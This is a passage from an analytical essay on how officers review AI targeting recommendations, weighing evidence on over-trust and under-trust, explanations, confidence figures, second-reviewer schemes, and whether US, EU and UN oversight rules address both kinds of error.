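Training can also teach people not to override a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. This rule suits a task that is nearly the same each time. A targeting system is used in new places and against an enemy who is trying to fool it, so its past successes are a weaker reason to defer to it.

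Good experience with one AI system can also lead people to trust the next one too much. Duan and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti also review, found that people tend to carry trust over from one AI to another but rarely from one human colleague to another. Officers therefore need training on the particular system they use, and probably need it again after a major update.

### Test results and confidence figures

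A reviewer can use a test result such as "90 per cent accurate" to judge how far to trust a system overall, but not to identify which recommendations are wrong. The result therefore mostly affects how much advice she accepts.

Sometimes a reviewer can make better decisions just by accepting more advice. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51 per cent of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. They would have done much better by accepting more of its advice, even if they got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

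A confidence figure for each recommendation can help more, if it is lower when the system is wrong. Suppose the system marks 800 of its 1,000 recommendations as confident, of which 8 are wrong, and 200 as doubtful, of which 92 are wrong. A reviewer who approved every confident recommendation and rejected every doubtful one, without examining any cases, would approve 8 wrong ones and reject 108 right ones. She would make far fewer errors of both kinds than the cautious officer.

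Real confidence figures are rarely that good, and the evidence on whether they help is mixed. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the interventions that helped people tell right advice from wrong in earlier research showed them how likely the advice was to be correct, how uncertain the system was about a case, or where it tended to be accurate.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words in the model's output, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but in general none made people better at relying on the right advice. Some participants became more confident after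 a poor decision.

A confidence figure also doesn't reflect errors the system can't detect, such as the outdated record in Minab.

### Do explanations inform or persuade?

In the Lieber Institute article, West Point professor Scott Sullivan argues that the law of targeting requires explanations. Commanders must verify that a target is military and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sullivan says that a commander can hardly do either if she doesn't know what information made the site a target or how the system weighed it. He fears that a reviewer without explanations is a human safeguard in name only.

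Experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees explanations may not be much of a safeguard either. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The AI combined evidence from photographs and the car's specifications. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a prose explanation, or both.

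| Added information | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conclusions | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |

People's ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′ values calculated here from the published rates, barely changed. The separate conclusions made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. Explanations clearly increased only the use of right advice, but the researchers found no sign that they helped people distinguish it from wrong advice. Participants with both kinds of information were correct about five percentage points more often than those with neither, because the AI was right three times out of four and they followed it more often. With an AI less accurate than its users, following it more often could have made their decisions worse.

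When people could see that the AI's conclusions from the photographs and the specifications matched, they followed wrong advice 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent when they saw only its overall advice. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its conclusions matched. Seeing a conflict made no difference to people's decisions. An officer might likewise be reassured when drone footage and intercepted messages point to the same house, even though both conclusions come from one model with the same blind spots.

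Persuasive explanations from language models can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction were fairly good at telling when to rely on it. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not make people's decisions more accurate.

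Studies of medical imaging show a similar pattern. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. According to Romeo and Conti's review, the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they encouraged radiologists to diagnose disease that was not there, probably by drawing attention away from the rest of the image. Other studies in the review found that complex explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones made over-reliance worse.

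Some results are more encouraging. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), who study operators of uninhabited vehicles, write that showing more of an automated system's reasoning typically makes people use its advice more accurately, but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. Operating these vehicles is closer to military work than pricing cars is.

Explanations probably help reviewers judge advice when they point to something reviewers can check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answer linked to sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations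 reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

A list of a building's suspicious features may persuade an officer that it is a command post. If the system also shows her the date of the record and the latest photograph, she can check whether the building has become a school. The extra detail that closed the gap in *Black Box Warfare* could have worked either by persuading reviewers or by helping them check the advice.

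Wood, who co-wrote *Stop Saying "AI"*, argues that soldiers need predictable behaviour more than explanations. The F/A-18 launch supports this view, since a pilot can rely on the flight computer without following its calculations. Predictability also helps with planning. A commander who knows that a system fails in fog can stop using it in fog without knowing why it fails.

Wood's argument is strongest for equipment that does the same job under known conditions. It is weaker for a system that nominates a particular house, because the officer can't tell from the system's average reliability whether this house is one of the exceptions. Sullivan is right that the officer needs to see the information behind the nomination, but an explanation of how the model processed it may do little more than make her more willing to approve.

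### Time, workload and feedback

More time helps if people use it to examine the case. Cao and colleagues found that people followed an AI's advice more closely when they had less time to decide after seeing it, while more time to look at the problem beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgment. These effects varied with the task. In the cognitive surrender study, a 30-second limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often. Persuasive explanations made decisions slower but no more accurate, so extra time spent reading the AI's argument may not help.

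Heavy workloads leave people less able to check advice, and Romeo and Conti report that the strain of difficult decisions contributes to over-reliance. Haste can also make reviewers both accept more wrong advice and reject more right advice. If it halved the discrimination of the cautious officer in the example, she would approve 27 wrong recommendations and reject 492 right ones. Reviewing 100 recommendations for ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, so a force that receives that many a day needs at least two full-time reviewers or a shorter list.

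Reviewers also need the authority to act on their doubts. Raees and Papangelis discuss a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on that judgment. An officer who recognises a bad target but can't remove it from the list meets only the first requirement.

Feedback has produced some of the clearest gains in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback and payment had a d′ (a measure of this ability) of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the comparison group. Jones and colleagues found that students could tell a good adviser from a bad one only when they learned the right answers.

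But feedback doesn't always work. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to match people's trust to a system's accuracy, and Romeo and Conti report that it did not help.

Officers would also struggle to get useful feedback, because they seldom learn whether a target they rejected was real. Reviewing a random sample of their decisions, including rejections, could show them when they accepted false targets and when they rejected real ones. Feedback is easier to give in exercises, since the organisers know the right answers, but officers may learn to spot only the kinds of error that organisers invent.

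### Recording one's own judgment first

Agudo and colleagues found that people who see an AI's answer before they form their own are more likely to adopt its mistakes. An obvious remedy is to require reviewers to record a judgment before they see the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three measures: having people record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. Romeo and Conti report that when the AI was right, people with these measures did about as well as people who saw its advice with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. When the AI was wrong, they relied on it significantly less. The measures together therefore helped people tell right advice from wrong, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of recording a judgment first. Participants preferred the simpler designs and trusted them more, so a force that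 chose software by user preference might choose a less effective design.

However, people may defend a judgment once they have recorded it. In a study of medical diagnosis, Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who judged first tended to keep their view when the AI disagreed, and became too trusting of later advice when it agreed. Doctors were more accurate when the AI went first, although its wrong advice then did more damage. Recording a judgment first may protect people from bad advice partly by making them resist all advice, as the students who guessed historical dates resisted each other's advice.

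### Calling in a second human

If people cling to their first answers, someone else could settle the disagreement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a scheme that they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

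If the people are each right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, and they all make their errors independently, the scheme is right with probability

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with the right one. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the total is about 83 per cent. A majority vote of three such people would be right 78 per cent of the time. One person with ordinary AI advice would be right only 75 per cent of the time, if she followed right and wrong advice as often as people did in the pooled data.

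In practice the gains were smaller. Across ten datasets, the scheme was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people with ordinary AI advice, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI also explained its answers, the scheme was clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on the fake hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than chance.

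However, the scheme does not reduce both errors. The first person and the AI disagreed in about 340 of every 1,000 cases, and the AI was right in roughly 210 of those.

| When the person and the AI disagree (per 1,000 cases) | Ordinary AI advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right but its answer loses (of 210) | 139 | 61 |
| The AI is wrong but its answer wins (of 130) | 26 | 69 |
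| Total errors | 165 | 130 |

The second person was hardly better at telling when the AI was right (a d′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43) but sided with it much more often. This helped because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but in targeting, the additional AI mistakes that people accept could include strikes on civilians.

An armed force could guard against this by adjusting how much evidence the AI needs to classify something as a target. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, show that the scheme's balance of errors depends on this threshold. If it is so high that the AI never classifies anything as a target, a strike goes ahead only when two people independently approve it. Less extreme thresholds would let the AI's output affect the decision while still making strikes harder to approve than to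 reject.

According to that paper, the scheme works best when the AI is at least roughly as accurate as the people and its errors do not coincide too often with theirs. In six civilian datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, the scheme was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, so the case for it depends on having good reasons to keep people in the decision.

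In a headquarters, it would be hard to ensure that the officer's errors are independent of the AI's. If both use a database that lists a school as a barracks, they will agree and nobody will call the second officer. The officer must also not know the AI's assessment. If the system nominated every site in her files, she already knows its assessment, so some files would have to describe sites it did not nominate.

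The scheme also needs staff and time. In the ten datasets, people and the AI disagreed in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, so 100 recommendations a day would require 20 to 49 extra judgments. Senior officers could make these judgments, since the scheme worked better when the second person was more skilled. The weakest performers were 17 percentage points more accurate when paired with strong second judges than when given AI advice. But an air-defence crew with ten seconds to identify an aircraft could use the scheme only if a second officer were already watching the same screen.

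Berger and colleagues also tested the scheme only by combining judgments that people had already made on their own, so no participant knew that someone else might settle the case. Officers who expect a colleague to catch their mistakes may take less care, and the scheme offers no protection when a careless officer agrees with a mistaken AI.

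## Do the rules on human oversight address both kinds of error?

The rules mostly don't address both. Where the main texts mention trust in AI, they warn against relying on it too much but not against rejecting its good advice. Governments also wrote many of the rules with weapons in mind, so it is often unclear whether the rules cover software that only makes recommendations.

### Which rules cover advice?

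The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of a department summary. This applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Some semi-autonomous weapons point out possible targets to their operators, so the directive covers some machine advice. But a program that headquarters staff use to list buildings as possible targets, days before any aircraft takes off, is not obviously part of a weapon. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*, such software probably faces less scrutiny than autonomous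 weapons and far fewer obstacles to deployment.

The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it. The deadline passed on 3 September, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 version two weeks later. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has also endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for military AI as well as autonomous weapons.

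Requiring "appropriate" judgment could rule out both errors, since an officer who rejects sound advice because she dislikes computers is also judging badly. But the word doesn't specify how to measure either error. Approval rates alone are not enough, because an officer who approves 90 per cent of one target list may be more careful than one who approves 40 per cent of a much worse list.

The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether a computer or a person proposed it. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines how this duty applies at each stage of using a system such as Lavender, from deciding who legally counts as a target to locating a particular person. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch's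 *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't choose a fast AI system and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for skipping checks.

At the United Nations, states discuss autonomous weapons and AI advice separately. The long-running talks on autonomous weapons concern systems that select and attack targets themselves. They had not produced a treaty by October 2026 and were due to report to a review conference that November. Separate exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 included decision support. In its briefing for those exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. A moratorium would prevent over-trust in AI by discarding all its advice, good and bad. Whether that would protect civilians depends on the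 accuracy of the human analysts who would do the work instead, which armed forces rarely measure.

### Warnings about one error

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, so it applies to AI advice. It is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train personnel to understand what a system can and can't do, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although people who understand a system's strengths may also be less likely to reject its good advice.

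Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on their output ("automation bias"). Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse it. The article has no similar requirement about the tendency to disregard output too often.

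The duty to help overseers understand a system's limits is probably more useful than the duty to warn them about automation bias, since a general warning may only make them more cautious.

Article 14 also has a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This should catch some false matches. But if the first person wrongly rejects a true match, nobody has to check that decision. This is reasonable when a false match could get an innocent person detained, but it shows that the lawmakers were thinking about false matches rather than missed ones.

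These rules do not bind armed forces, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can apply if police use the same software against ordinary crime. A European police officer could therefore have stronger legal protection against automation bias than a military officer choosing missile targets.

The American military's targeting doctrine also warns about over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Mail.ru's Russian summary of Bloomberg's report says the doctrine tells forces to be careful not to depend too heavily on AI output without human control.

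The emphasis on over-trust has a good legal reason. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and permits attacks on lawful military targets, but it doesn't oblige anyone to attack. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) treats this asymmetry as central to how the law regulates war. An officer who wrongly approves a strike on a school may therefore break the law. Wrongly rejecting a strike on an arms depot is usually legal, though it may harm the officer's own side.

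However, that reason only applies to advice to attack. A system can also warn that a target record is out of date or that an aircraft is civilian, and an officer who ignores a correct warning may kill people the law protects. Commanders reportedly set aside such alerts before the strike on the school in Minab. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology that makes more precautions possible can raise the legal standard an armed force must meet. On that view, ignoring a reliable warning could be a failure to take precautions. Rules that only tell officers to be sceptical of AI could make them more likely to ignore correct warnings, since scepticism of a machine's warnings leads to more strikes.

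### Speed and the approval button

These texts call for human judgment, but the Pentagon wants faster decisions. Its 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around current AI, according to Military Times. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says the new targeting doctrine predicts that AI will speed up operations. According to the doctrine, a human now initiates actions, but in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

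If officers only monitor, they no longer stop a strike by hesitating or being busy with something else. Algorithm aversion would then protect civilians only if an officer acted on her doubts in time, and errors of omission would matter much more.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses raised this problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot an error and intervene fast enough.

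An officer who approves 95 of 100 recommended targets may have examined each one or none of them. To demonstrate control, a record would have to show that the officer rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

Another witness, Steve Feldstein, pointed out that before anyone consults the software, commanders also decide how much civilian harm to accept. If they set that level too high, an officer who judges every recommendation correctly by their rules could still approve strikes she should not, and better oversight of advice would not fix the rules.

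### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and the rule would not apply to defensive systems that have to react at once.

ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. With less than about three seconds, people could not form even a basic picture of the traffic. They improved up to about seven seconds and gained little after that. But a driver can see the road in front of her, while a targeting officer may need to find out whether a building has changed hands since the last photograph, which she cannot learn by looking at the recommendation for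 longer.

The paper recommends a minimum of five seconds, but it also describes the choice between automatic and manual control as meaningless when the operator has ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum and not a guarantee of meaningful oversight, but it is hard to defend a minimum that is too short for meaningful oversight by the paper's own account.

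The exceptions weaken the rule further. Patriot is a defensive system that has to react quickly, so the rule might not have applied to the cases that ARI uses to justify it. In one of those cases, according to ARI, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. A delay of even a few seconds might have let the crew stop it.

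The proposal would change almost nothing for decision-support systems, because it covers autonomous attacks, not recommendations, and Israeli officers reportedly already spent 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender. In the aircraft task, people who had 7 or 10 seconds still made both kinds of error.

A limit on workload would be a better rule for advice. Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of AI systems within the "cognitive capacities of users". An armed force could set the limit by measuring how many recommendations a reviewer can handle per shift before she gets worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. The limit would also protect good advice, since hurried reviewers may reject more of it.

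### Records and outside tests

Several witnesses at the September hearing wanted to be able to trace decisions afterwards. Mysyshyn called for decisions to be traceable throughout a system's life. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether outsiders could audit a system's decisions at all, since it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex model reached a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon say in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI was involved.

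Klasing's proposal would fill a gap, but like any review limited to strikes, it would miss the sound recommendations that officers rejected. To measure both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice, a record would need the officer's first judgment, the advice, the evidence on her screen and her final decision, even when she said no. Auditors could then check a sample of these records to see whether officers approve the model's mistakes as often as its correct recommendations, without understanding how the model works.

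How the records are used also matters. If officers receive the results of an audit, they get feedback, which is one of the few things that have helped people tell right advice from wrong. If superiors use the records only to find someone to blame, officers may protect themselves by rejecting doubtful and sound recommendations alike, or by approving whatever the system recommends so that they can cite it in their defense.

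Shoker and Dorsey want independent tests before armed forces use a system. They argue that AI companies mostly test their models in controlled settings, which reveals little about how an officer will use one under pressure. A proper test would cover the model together with its data, its display, the people who use it, their commanders and the pace of work. This fits the evidence, because the same model can help one group and be a danger to another. They mention over-reliance among the risks to test for, but the same test, if done with real officers, could also measure under-reliance.

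Such a test needs more mistakes than a good system normally makes. If officers approve around 20 per cent of wrong recommendations, testers need roughly 250 wrong recommendations to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. If a tenth of the system's recommendations are wrong, officers would have to review about 2,500 to see that many. Testers could save time by planting extra errors, but officers might then notice that the system had become unreliable and grow more suspicious than they would be in a war.

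ARI would also require developers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. This is a stronger idea than its five-second rule. Maven's developers, for example, first trained it on images of the Middle East, and it performed poorly when the Americans used it for Ukraine, until the developers added images from there. An officer who knew this would have had a specific reason to distrust the system in Ukraine but not in the Middle East.

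The Pentagon has fewer people to carry out any such checks. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, Shoker and Dorsey report. The Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and faster checks are not necessarily more accurate.

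### When the advice is right

All these proposals aim to stop officers from acting on wrong advice. The Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky raise a different worry in "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", part of International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). Their worry would remain even if every recommendation were correct and every officer reviewed it carefully.

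Armed forces have held back from attacking lawful targets for moral and practical reasons, and because they lacked the capacity, which AI now expands. Shereshevsky is especially worried about wars in which the two sides hate each other. In such wars moral restraint is also weak, so little may stop an armed force from fighting at the limit of what the law permits.

Suppose a system never makes a mistake, and each strike it recommends is expected to kill two civilians, which lawyers always accept as proportionate to the military advantage. A force that can find and strike 100 targets a year would kill about 200 civilians. If the system lets the force strike 5,000, it would kill about 10,000, even though no officer has trusted the advice too much or broken the law.

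The rule of proportionality doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each attack separately. In *Strategic Proportionality*, Lubell and Cohen (2020) warned that civilian deaths could rise to intolerable levels even if each attack is proportionate, and proposed a principle for judging the harm of a war as a whole. AI makes this problem more urgent by speeding up attacks. According to Shoker and Dorsey, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

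The argument also means that refusing to act on advice is not always a sign of under-trust. An officer may fully believe a system's identification of a barracks and still decide not to bomb it, because the war is nearly over or the soldiers inside are conscripts who pose little threat. She trusts the advice and is using the freedom the law gives her, but someone who looked only at her approval rate would count this as rejecting good advice. A campaign to reduce algorithm aversion could make officers less restrained if their superiors treated every refusal as a mistake.

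Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies, including building restraint into the software. Shereshevsky describes one in detail, a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets.

A threshold of five expected deaths would not stop any of the strikes in the example above, because each is expected to kill two people. It limits the harm from each attack, but Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned about the number of attacks. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would directly reduce that number. If only one target in fifty qualified, the force would be back to 100 strikes a year.

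Shereshevsky concedes that a high-value target would be hard to define. He also accepts that the change could backfire if the defending side placed more of its soldiers and equipment among civilians, knowing that the attacker could no longer strike them there. Armed forces could also get around the rule, because an analyst can rewrite a system's output as an ordinary intelligence report, as reportedly happened with the Chinese ship. And if the systems prove better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, a stricter rule for machine-assisted strikes would encourage commanders to use the less accurate method.

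He also acknowledges that the argument about the number of targets is theoretical. His experiment with Shandler and Gross tested only how people respond to recommendations. Nobody knows whether an armed force determined to destroy a city would do much less damage without these systems, or would keep striking as many targets as its human analysts could find.
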